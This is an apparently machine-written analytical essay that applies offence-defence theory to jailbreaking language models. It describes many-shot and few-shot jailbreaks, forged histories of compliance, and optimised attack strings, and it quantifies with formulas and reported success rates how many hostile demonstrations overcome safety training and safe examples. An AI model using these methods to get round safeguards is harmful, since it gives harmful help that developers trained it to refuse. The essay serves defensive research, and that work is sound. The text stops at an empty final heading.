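# Does in-context steering favour attackers or defenders of model safety?

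## Learning from the prompt, and its use for attack and defence

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. Changing the prompt can change the output a great deal. In-context steering means using text in the prompt to change how a model behaves, for harm or for safety. Someone who wants help with a crime can use it to get past a model's refusals, and the company that runs the model can use it to make those refusals firmer, in both cases without altering the model. Scholars of international security use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative ease of attacking and defending under given technology and conditions. The idea also applies to a capability that attackers and defenders of AI models share.

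### What the model reads

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is all the text that the model can take into account at once. It includes instructions, earlier messages, documents, images, the output of tools and the reply in progress. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory in its developer documentation (*Context windows*), and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. At the start of 2023, context windows held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). The company's current models hold a million, but accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

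A chat model receives its prompt as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. The system prompt comes first and contains standing instructions that the user usually does not see. User turns contain what the person types, and assistant turns contain the model's replies. Tool messages contain the output of programs the model has called, such as the text of a web page.

Companies train their models to give these sources different weight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks fixed rules from OpenAI first, then OpenAI's system messages, then messages from the business that built the application, then messages from users. Assistant turns, tool output and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should not obey an instruction it finds in a web page.

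The model still reads all of this as one sequence of tokens, and it follows the ranking only as far as training has taught it to. Training can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions. Anthropic trained two of its current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to resist instructions planted in tool output. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns that these two may ignore a genuine system message that comes straight after a tool result.

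### Learning a task from examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The prompt often contains demonstrations, also called shots, which are example exchanges for the model to imitate.

A harmless experiment with reversed labels shows that models can learn from the prompt. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models short texts to classify, such as film reviews, after 16 demonstrations of each class. They flipped the labels in the demonstrations, so that praise was labelled "negative" and complaint "positive". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would stay accurate, while one that followed them would score below chance, which was 50%. The average accuracy of text-davinci-002,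 a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models barely changed. Versions of Google's PaLM with extra training in following instructions never dropped below chance, while the plain versions went as low as 31%, so the extra training had made the models rely more on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Those models are long out of use, and later work on small open models complicates the link with size. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations from a set of film reviews. The model scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so the flipped examples disrupted the old rule without teaching the new one. Eight demonstrations may be too few. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026)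 got small models of the same generation to adopt scrambled labels for financial news, though this took many more demonstrations than teaching them a personality did. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels from the prompt.

Researchers disagree about how models learn from examples in the prompt. Some think the model performs a kind of Bayesian inference, working out which of its training tasks the examples come from. Others think it runs something like a learning algorithm as it reads. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) argues for a cruder process, in which the model picks its answer from the labels it is shown. Liu gave six small models eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.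 One of the models, Qwen3-8B, still scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but scored zero when all eight were. In another model, the middle layers encoded the right answer and later layers overrode it. The result shows that a uniform run of examples can displace an answer the model has available, but it is a weak guide to how a large chat model handles a dangerous request, because the models tested had no chat or safety training and answered in single words.

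### Safety training and jailbreaks

A model fresh from its first training continues harmful text as readily as any other. Its developer then trains it further, so that refusals become the likely reply to harmful requests. Likely is as far as this goes. Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources:

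P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S

Here P_H is the distribution of harmful replies, P_S is the distribution of safe ones, and λ is the weight on harm. Safety training shrinks λ, but Wei and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect λ to reach exactly zero, because language is too complex and the training text contains toxic material. Splitting replies into two separate distributions is an idealisation, but developers also report that training falls short in practice. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as it intends. No training process covers every situation that arises in real use, and a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons that produce wrong ones in other situations.

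In-context learning can raise or lower the remaining probability that a model complies with a harmful request. Wei and colleagues used the same procedure to test both directions. When they put harmful requests with compliant answers in the prompt, models from 2023 and 2024 became more likely to comply with a new harmful request. When they paired similar requests with refusals, the models became more likely to refuse. Unlike in the sentiment experiment, where the examples and the test shared a task, these examples could concern a different subject from the final request because they conveyed a general readiness to comply or refuse.

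A ranking of instructions also does not easily cover demonstrations of this kind, because an example contains no instruction for the model to disregard. OpenAI does ask that the model's own earlier messages not influence how it interprets higher-ranked rules, but this too is a goal of training.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Methods include demonstrations of compliance, strings of characters optimised by computer search, and invented scenarios that disguise the request. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with many demonstrations of compliance.

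### Counting successful attacks

Studies measure a jailbreak's strength by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it obtains a harmful answer. The simplest way to count successes is to search each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and score every reply without one as a success. This can count a reply as a failure when it opens with an apology but then supplies what the attacker asked for, and as a success when it contains no refusal but wanders off the subject or offers only generalities. Zeming Wei and colleagues used phrase matching on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, and acknowledged that it "may not be fully reliable". They therefore had a second language model judge the replies as well, and people settled any disagreements between the two methods.

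Even with careful judging, harmful-answer rates are not comparable across test sets. Without any attack, Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 1% of the requests from AdvBench and 19% of those from HarmBench, another collection with its own judge model. The figures for a 2023 version of GPT-4 were 0% and 11%. An attack on Vicuna that scores 20% has therefore had a real effect if the test set is AdvBench, but almost none if it is HarmBench.

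### Fine-tuning and edited activations

Text in the prompt affects a model only while it stays in the context window, and anyone who can send a prompt can use it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples, so its effects last from one conversation to the next, and it can succeed where prompting fails. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) compares the two on a puzzle in which the model must judge whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very poorly. Fine-tuning did much better, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples did best.

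Activation steering changes the numbers that pass through a network as it runs, without changing its weights. Bigelow and colleagues recorded these activations for two contrasting sets of text, took the average difference, and added a multiple of it back in at one layer. They compared the effect with that of demonstrations in the prompt, measuring both in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. An edit of a given size shifted the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contained, as if training had given the model a different prior, meaning its tendency before the prompt supplies any evidence. Each demonstration added further evidence, but slightly less than the one before. A formula combining these two effects predicted behaviour in held-out tests with an average correlation of 0.98, across five undesirable or gloomy personas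 in a model with 8 billion parameters. Very large edits broke this pattern and pushed the answers towards chance.

Both methods need access to the model's internals. Anyone has that access to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model controls that access, so attackers and most defenders can work only through text.

### Who can write into the prompt

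Five parties matter, and they differ in what they can write and in what they want.

| Party | What it can put in the prompt | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trains the model | The highest-ranking system messages | A useful model that causes no serious harm and no legal or reputational damage |
| Deployer, which builds a product on the model | Standing instructions, demonstrations, tool definitions | A product that serves its customers and keeps to its rules |
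| Ordinary user | Messages and files | Good answers, including to questions that only sound dangerous |
| Hostile user | The same, or everything a deployer can write if the attacker opens a deployer's account | Help that the model would normally refuse |
| Outsider | Text in a web page, email or document that the model later reads | To turn the model against its user or deployer, for example to leak data |

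OpenAI calls the deployer the "developer", and Anthropic calls it the "operator". In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic counts itself, operators and users as the model's "principals", the parties it should help. The outsider is not a principal, and the outsider's text reaches the model only because someone asked it to read something.

A hostile user with a deployer's account can control more of the prompt than one who types into a chat window. OpenAI lets customers of its API send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never wrote. This lets honest deployers supply demonstrations, but it also lets attackers forge a history of compliance. In such applications, the model cannot detect whether there is an end user separate from the deployer. However, Anthropic tells organisations that their instructions cannot switch off Claude's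 built-in safety guidelines, so an attacker with a deployer's account still needs a jailbreak.

Deployers on Anthropic's platform can also add system text after the user's messages. This text takes precedence over both those messages and the original system prompt.

Defence is harder to score than attack because a defender must block harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, is therefore also a failure of defence, and it affects ordinary users. Anthropic faced this trade-off with many-shot jailbreaking. A shorter context window would have prevented the attack entirely, but users would have lost the benefit of long inputs, so the company looked for other remedies.

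Models now learn more from their prompts, partly because they can take longer inputs and partly because they learn faster. When Bigelow and colleagues repeated their persona tests on a model of 70 billion parameters, it began to match the persona after a few demonstrations, while the smaller models often needed more. A model that quickly picks up compliance from examples may pick up refusal just as quickly, so learning more from context could help either attackers or defenders.

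## What it means to say that attack or defence has the advantage

Offence-defence theory began as a theory about states. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked why countries that want only to keep what they have still arm against each other and sometimes go to war. His explanation starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. There was no world government to guarantee that Britain wouldn't do so, so those countries had reason to build their own fleets.

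### Jervis's two variables

The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. For Jervis, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He splits this into two questions: how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, and whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

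The relative cost of attack and defence matters most for arms races. If less than a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the race slows. Whether striking first is an advantage matters most in a crisis, when a state that fears an attack may decide to strike first.

Comparing prices is not enough to establish whether attack or defence has the advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts noticed that $20,000 missiles could destroy $500,000 tanks, and the first studies concluded that defence had regained the advantage. Later studies of the same war questioned this conclusion, and Jervis declined to judge which side had the advantage.

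The dilemma also depends on what Jervis calls distinguishability, or how far weapons and policies for defence differ from those for attack. Forts cannot advance into a neighbour's territory, so a state that relies on them poses little threat to others. Tanks are harder to classify. German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but a concentrated French armoured reserve would have been the best means of cutting them off. Jervis accepted that almost no weapon is useful only for attack, but he disagreed with some diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars, who concluded that every weapon could serve either purpose. He argued that some weapons are almost purely defensive, and that with many others one can judge which use predominates.

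Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma remains, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning of it | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack |

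Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, largely because its leaders misread the technology. They expected a short war that whoever moved first would win. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argued that if the leaders had known this, they would have been in the doubly stable world. He thought that in most periods of history, defence has had the advantage and armies have been able to both attack and defend.

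### The balance as a ratio of costs

The relative ease of attack and defence is hard to quantify. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Suppose a country spends $2 billion on defending a province, and its neighbour would need $6 billion of forces to take it. The ratio of attack cost to defence cost is 3, so defence has the advantage. A new aircraft then cuts the cost of attack to $3 billion, and the ratio falls to 1.5. Defence is still cheaper than attack, but the aircraft has moved the balance towards attack, and a neighbour with $4 billion to spend can now take the province when it couldn't before.

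The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants. An essay from The Course Correct, a series on defensive technology, describes a hypothetical invader that must outspend the defender three to one to seize half of a mountainous country. Seizing all of it might need only equal spending, because the small population would have to spread itself too thin. Making the country a little harder to invade could then tempt the invader to try to seize all of it.

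Researchers still use the definition. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess what drones do for Taiwan using four indicators from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, optimality (whether each side makes the best use of what it has) and how forces fight. They conclude that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine.

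### Objections and replies

The political scientist Jack Levy concluded in 1984 that the offence-defence balance was too vague and too broad to be useful in theory. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, Lynn-Jones (2001) still found four definitions in use. Some theorists count only technology, so the whole world has a single balance at any given time. Others add doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy. Critics object that a balance with so many factors can't be measured, and that including them makes the theory's main prediction, that war is more likely when conquest is easy, nearly true by definition. They also say Glaser and Kaufmann confuse the balance with the power and skill of particular states.

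Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics had exaggerated how hard the balance is to measure. Lynn-Jones proposed a practical way to measure it, modelled on the inflation index. That index is imperfect, since it tracks a basket of goods that most people do not regularly buy, but it still reveals trends. Each year the US Army would give one commander a fixed sum to defend a position, and let an opposing commander spend more and more until the attack succeeded at a chosen rate, such as 70% or 90% of the time. Both could buy any conventional weapons at current prices and use them as they thought best. The sum the attacker needed would be that year's balance, and a rise would mean that defence had grown stronger. The absolute figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but comparing years would isolate the effect of new technology.

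In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, Lieber (2000) examined railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He accepted that technology can occasionally favour attack or defence, but found that leaders' beliefs about which had the advantage had little effect on the likelihood of war.

Lynn-Jones conceded part of this. Most supporters of the theory regard nuclear weapons as the clearest case of a defensive advantage, because an attacker cannot escape retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly, but they also ran a vigorous arms race, which should have been unnecessary if defence had the advantage. He found many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but recommended that scholars stop looking for a single balance and accept that they have several theories with different definitions.

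The measurement problem is manageable if we choose a narrow definition and keep to it. Lieber's objection is a more serious problem for the theory as an explanation of war. It matters less for language models, because it is useful to know how much effort a jailbreak takes even if that doesn't help predict international conflict. A version of the objection still applies, though, because making an attack easier does not necessarily lead more people to attempt it.

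### From armies to language models

Any of Jervis's states may attack or defend, which creates the security dilemma and gives each pair of states two cost ratios. In another example from The Course Correct, country A would have to spend three times as much on attacking country B as B spends on defence, but B could attack A for a sixth of what A's defence would cost. The product of the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, is 1/2. Because this is below 1, both countries have reason to prefer attack, even though B is well defended.

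A model's developer and a hostile user have fixed roles, so only one ratio matters. The developer cannot protect itself by jailbreaking the attacker first, so the question of who should strike first does not arise. Jervis described a similar case, in which people who put bars on their windows need alarm no one but criminals. Developers and attackers respond to each other's moves, and the result can look like an arms race, but mutual fear does not drive it.

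The developer also controls the terrain in a way that armies usually don't, because it builds the model and decides how long a prompt the model will accept. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's. Among them are that defenders determine the digital terrain and that attackers need only one success. Both apply to jailbreaks. A developer can retrain the model or shorten its context window, while a hostile user can try again after each refusal until something works or the developer closes the account.

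Jervis's states need distinguishability to arm without alarming each other, while a model developer needs it to block harmful uses without losing good ones. In-context steering is closer to the tank than to the fort, because an honest deployer's demonstrations and an attacker's forged history of compliance can arrive in the same format. Where the developer cannot tell them apart, stronger defences also lead to over-refusal, in which the model turns down ordinary users' legitimate requests. Lohn makes a similar point about cyber security, where the burdens of living with strong attackers include having to remember thirty passwords or work on computers cut off from outside networks.

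With these changes, Jervis's grid still describes a developer's situation reasonably well:

- If attacks are expensive and harmful prompts stand out, the developer can prevent most misuse at little cost to anyone else.
- If attacks are expensive but harmful and legitimate prompts look alike, the developer can still hold attackers off, but ordinary users get more refusals.
- If attacks are cheap and harmful prompts stand out, some attacks succeed, but the developer can see them coming and respond.
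- If attacks are cheap and the prompts look alike, the developer has to accept a good deal of misuse, a good deal of over-refusal, or some of each.

The outcome differs too. War is an event, and Jervis wanted to know what makes it break out. Misuse is a rate. People attempt it all the time, some attempts succeed, and the harm accumulates:

total harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × average harm per success

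Attack success rates from test sets help estimate only the middle term, and the other two are much harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but notes that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Average success rates also mislead for the most dangerous requests, because if one successful answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, even a very low rate may be too high.

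Deterrence carries over poorly to model safety. Jervis treated nuclear weapons as equivalent to a defensive advantage because the attacker would be destroyed in turn, even though neither side can stop the missiles. A developer can close a hostile user's account or go to the police, but a banned user may be able to sign up again under another name, and an attacker who runs a downloaded open-weight model has no account to close.

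Another difference is that an army must fight again for each new fortress, while attackers and defenders of a model may be able to spread a large initial effort over many later uses. A hostile user can copy a working jailbreak that someone else has published, and a developer can apply one improvement to every copy of the model it hosts.

### Four claims behind one phrase

"In-context steering favours attackers" could mean that attack is cheaper than defence, that attack gains more from the next dollar spent, that a new capability has moved the balance towards attack, or that total harm has risen. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

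An invented example makes this easier to see. Economists use formulas called contest success functions to turn the spending of two sides into one side's chance of winning. A simple one is

p = A / (A + kD)

where p is the chance that an attempted jailbreak succeeds, A is what the attacker spends on the attempt, and D is what the developer spends on defence for each attempt. The number k stands for the strength of the defence: it is the amount of attack spending that matches one dollar of defence. When A equals kD, the attacker has an even chance.

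Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that learns more from its prompt, and that this helps the developer's safety instructions more than it helps jailbreaks. The value of k rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Meanwhile, the product becomes more popular with all users, including hostile ones.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's spending per attempt | $20 | $20 |
| Developer's spending per attempt | $10 | $10 |
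| Strength of defence (k) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 71% |
| Attack spending needed for an even chance | $5 | $8 |
| Attempts per month | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Successful attacks per month | 800 | 1,071 |

Against $10 of defence, an attacker has an even chance of success after spending $5 with the old model or $8 with the new one. By that standard, attack is cheaper than defence with both models, but the new model has moved the balance towards defence. An extra dollar does more for the developer than for the attacker. With the old model, it lowers the attacker's success rate by 1.6 percentage points if spent on defence, and raises it by 0.8 if spent on attack. Total harm has still gone up, assuming that each success does the same damage, because 50% more people are trying.

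The balance can also move towards attack while the number of successful attacks falls. If k had dropped to 0.4, the balance would have moved towards attack and the success rate would have risen to 83%. But if attempts had also fallen to 900 a month, attackers would have succeeded 750 times, fewer than before.

In this formula, an extra dollar always does more for whichever side is spending less. By contrast, in models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe found in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that growing investment favours attack at low levels of spending and defence at high ones.

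Even between states, the theory's original setting, a shift towards attack does not always leave everyone worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, because the states can then keep the peace with few weapons. It falls as attack gains ground, but beyond a certain point it begins to rise again. This curve may not hold for jailbreaks, because the model lets both sides attack.

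### Why the direction of change matters more

Lohn argues that defining a single offence-defence balance for cyber conflict is probably neither feasible nor desirable. People use the term for the likelihood of conflict, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce and everyday inconvenience, so the answer can depend on which meaning is used. Estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs also vary by a factor of a million. Lohn doubts that knowing who is ahead today would be much use, because the goal is to shift the balance further towards defence either way. He considers it more useful to ask whether and how AI will change the balance. He lists 44 expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds no single answer, since AI would improve some aspects, worsen others and leave some unchanged.

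In the invented example, which side is ahead depends on the success rate chosen, which is another reason to prefer the direction of change. With the old model, an attacker who wants an even chance of success must spend $5 against $10 of defence, a cost ratio of 0.5, so attack looks cheap. An attacker who wants to succeed 80% of the time must spend $20, a ratio of 2, so defence looks cheap. With the new model, the ratios are 0.8 and 3.2. Both have risen by a factor of 1.6, so the balance has moved towards defence at either success rate.

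A new model could make it harder for attackers to succeed once but easier for them to succeed reliably. Whether the advantage had shifted towards attackers or defenders would then depend on which of these standards was used. So any claim about a shift needs a stated aim for each side. The attacker's aim is to get a usable answer to a harmful request at a given success rate, and the developer's is to keep attacks below a given success rate without refusing more than a given share of legitimate requests.

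From here on, we say that attackers have the advantage if, as in-context learning improves, the resources they need to reach their aim fall by a larger factor than the resources defenders need to reach theirs. Defenders have the advantage if the reverse is true. These resources may be demonstrations, money, computing power or working time.

Attack and defence can both become easier at the same time. Suppose a jailbreak that once took 200 demonstrations now takes 50, and a developer who once needed eight demonstrations of refusal now needs two. Each side needs a quarter as many as before, so neither has gained on the other. If the developer still needed eight, attackers would have gained, even though they would still need far more demonstrations than the developer.

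Lynn-Jones's military exercise suggests a way to measure this. A tester would fix the defender's budget, raise the attacker's until attacks succeeded at a chosen rate, and repeat the test with each new model. Both sides could choose their best methods, so the attacker would use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The tester would also have to hold over-refusal steady. Lynn-Jones left nuclear weapons out of his exercise because they might give the defender an absolute advantage. A test of in-context steering would leave out fine-tuning for the opposite reason, since anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can train it to comply and has little need for a clever prompt. The test would show how the resources needed for a successful attack had changed, but estimating how many people would be willing to commit those resources would require evidence about real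 use.

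## How many examples each side needs

A theorem by Zeming Wei and colleagues predicts how many demonstrations attackers and defenders each need. It treats a chat model as a mixture of harmful and safe behaviour. Training sets the prior weight on harmful behaviour, λ, and the examples in the prompt then shift weight towards whichever behaviour explains them better. Examples of complying with harmful requests therefore increase the weight on harmful behaviour, and examples of refusing them reduce it.

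### Each side on its own

The evidence per demonstration, written Δ, is how far one example moves the log-odds between harmful and safe behaviour. If Δ is 1, each example of compliance multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7. Suppose λ is 0.001, so the odds start at 1 to 999. After one example they are 2.7 to 999, after two they are 7.4 to 999, and after seven they are 1,097 to 999, slightly above even.

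Reaching even odds is not enough for an attacker who wants reliable answers. The theorem therefore includes a tolerance, ε, for how far the model may still fall short of purely harmful behaviour (for the attacker) or purely safe behaviour (for the defender). The attacker can reach this target with

(1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

demonstrations, and the defender can reach it with

(1/Δ) × (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

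The only difference is in the middle term. The attacker has to overcome the safety training, which costs ln(1/λ). The defender is pushing the model the way it already leans, so its middle term is close to zero. With λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give these numbers:

| | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for attack | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Demonstrations for defence | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Cost ratio | 2.9 | 2.9 |
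| Gap | 6.9 | 3.5 |

If a model learns twice as much from each example, attackers and defenders each need half as many. The attacker then needs between three and four more examples than the defender, down from about seven more. The ratio between the two numbers stays the same because Δ cancels out, so neither side has gained under the definition we adopted.

Better safety training raises the ratio. If the developer cuts λ from one in a thousand to one in a million, the attacker needs 17.5 demonstrations at Δ = 1 while the defender still needs 3.7, so the ratio rises from 2.9 to 4.7. But the attacker needs only about seven more examples to overcome this thousandfold cut in λ, because the number required depends on the logarithm of the prior.

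Under the theorem's assumptions, these formulas give a number of examples that is guaranteed to be enough, but fewer might do. The guarantee is fairly tight for the attacker, since an exact calculation for the same case gives 9.9 examples instead of 10.6. The defender's is very loose, because a model with λ = 0.001 behaves harmfully only 0.1% of the time, well within a tolerance of 5%, so a defender who isn't under attack needs no examples. The ratio of 2.9 is therefore best read as a comparison of the two guarantees rather than of how many examples each side actually needs.

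Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had already proved almost the same bound for attack. Their bound counts sentences of hostile text instead of example exchanges and has ln 4 in place of ln 2. They also estimated the bound's quantities for Meta's Llama models, using how readily the models expressed certain attitudes, such as opposition to immigration. The logarithm of 1/λ was between 18 and 30, which puts the prior between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. The evidence per sentence was between 5 and 20, much larger than in the example above. For one of these attitudes in Llama 2 13B Chat, the two estimates implied that about three sentences would make the model express the attitude, and it did so after roughly that many.

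Nobody can extract the harmful component of a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in. Their estimates are therefore rough, but they suggest that a tiny prior gives little protection if each piece of evidence is strong.

In the same experiments, each sentence provided about five times as much evidence in a model with safety training as in one without it. Training may make harmful behaviour rarer but also more distinct from safe behaviour, so that each hostile example provides stronger evidence. In an invented case, training cuts the prior from 10% to 0.1% and raises Δ from 0.4 to 2. The number of examples an attacker needs for an even chance then falls from 5.5 to 3.5, even though the model is far safer when nobody attacks it. Wolf and colleagues left this effect of training as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is limited to two attitudes in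 one family of 2023 models.

### When both sides supply examples

In practice, both sides can write into the same prompt. A deployer might put examples of refusal in the system prompt, and a hostile user might then add examples of compliance. The calculation below is our own inference from the mixture model, not a result from Wei and colleagues.

Suppose the prompt holds A hostile demonstrations and D safe ones, each carrying the same evidence. Every hostile example adds Δ to the log-odds of harm and every safe one subtracts Δ:

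log-odds of harm = ln(λ/(1 − λ)) + Δ(A − D)

The attacker has an even chance when this equals zero, which happens when

A − D = (1/Δ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

The attacker needs more hostile examples than safe ones, and the size of this surplus depends only on the prior and Δ. With a prior of λ = 0.001, the surplus is 6.9 examples at Δ = 1 and 3.5 at Δ = 2. To succeed 95% of the time, the attacker needs a surplus of about 9.9 at Δ = 1 and 4.9 at Δ = 2.

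A few safe examples are enough when nobody is attacking, because the model already leans towards safety and the examples only confirm it. They are not enough against a longer attack, because each safe example cancels only one hostile example. Two safe examples raise the number of hostile examples the attacker needs from seven to nine, and 50 raise it to 57. The attacker can match any number the defender supplies, as long as there is room in the context window.

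The ratio of the attacker's examples to the defender's also approaches 1 as both sides add more. An attacker needs 17 examples against ten safe ones, or 1.7 times as many, and 107 against a hundred, or 1.07 times as many.

Stronger learning favours the attacker when both sides supply examples, although it was neutral when each side acted alone. To keep the attacker below an even chance against 20 hostile examples, a defender needs 14 safe ones at Δ = 1 and 17 at Δ = 2. An attacker facing ten safe examples needs 17 hostile ones at Δ = 1 but only 14 at Δ = 2. Safety training gives the defender a fixed head start in log-odds, and the attacker needs fewer examples to offset it when each example shifts the log-odds more. This result assumes that Δ rises equally for both sides and that the developer doesn't use the same advance to lower λ.

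Wolf and colleagues published a counterpart to the surplus. They proved that when a developer places protective text at the start of the prompt, the amount of hostile text that guarantees failure grows in proportion to the length of the protective text. Their theorem doesn't assume that hostile and protective sentences carry equal evidence. With the values they measured on Llama 2 13B Chat, it allows for up to 1.5 hostile sentences per protective sentence, plus a smaller term for random variation. In their experiment, the model's default protective prompt delayed failure by about one sentence.

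Two other results from the same paper concern defences that use the model's own output. In a live conversation, each refusal stays in the context and works like a safe example, so an attacker who proceeds turn by turn has to supply more text in total than one who sends a single long prompt. An attacker who can forge the assistant's turns does not need the extra text. The developer can also generate several replies and release only the safest. Choosing among n replies adds ln n to the attacker's bracket, so at Δ = 1, if the developer generates a hundred replies to every request, the attacker needs fewer than five extra demonstrations to compensate.

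### Experiments with real models

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with requests from AdvBench. With 20 demonstrations of compliance, the success rate rose from zero to 81%.

They also set hostile examples directly against safe ones, on the small open model Vicuna-7B:

| Hostile demonstrations | Attack success, no safe examples | Attack success, two safe examples |
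|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 45% | 36% |
| 10 | 87% | 56% |

As the surplus predicts, two refusals almost eliminated the one-example attack, but ten hostile examples still succeeded more often than not. If all examples carried equal evidence, two safe ones would cancel two hostile ones whatever the length of the attack. But by interpolating between the measured points on the log-odds scale, we estimate that they cancelled less than one of the five hostile examples and about four of the ten. Success rates averaged over many requests are also only a rough proxy for the weight on harm in a single reply, so the table can't establish whether hostile or safe examples carry more evidence.

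The undefended column also departs from the simple model, because later demonstrations add less to the log-odds than earlier ones. Vicuna's rate without an attack is 1%. From there, the first demonstration adds about 2.2 to the log-odds, each of the next four adds about 0.6, and each of the last five adds about 0.4.

Safe examples did better against a different kind of attack, in which a computer searches for strings of characters that make the model comply. Wei and colleagues tested an adaptive version, which ran the search against a model that already had the safe examples in its prompt. The attack succeeded 40% of the time on average across three models, down from 65% without the defence. That is a useful reduction from a few lines of text, but an attacker who can try several times would still expect to get through.

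Newer models resist hostile examples much better, and safe examples add little to that resistance. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten safe examples against 32 hostile ones on HarmBench. A guard model, a separate model that checks whether text breaks a policy, scored the replies.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ten safe examples |
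|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% |

On AdvBench, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded 10.1% of the time, whereas the 2023 GPT-4 had failed 81% of the time. The two studies used different scoring, but that is hardly enough to explain so large a gap. In terms of the mixture model, either GPT-4o had a lower prior or each hostile example carried less evidence. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro too.

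The defence figures warrant some caution. Chen and colleagues ran the ten-example defence as a rival to their own method, so they had little incentive to make it work as well as possible. They also attribute the 63.5% result for Llama to 32 hostile examples in one place and 64 in another, so it is unclear how many the attack used. But in both this experiment and the Vicuna one, the attack kept most of its strength when hostile examples far outnumbered safe ones.

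### Testing the assumptions

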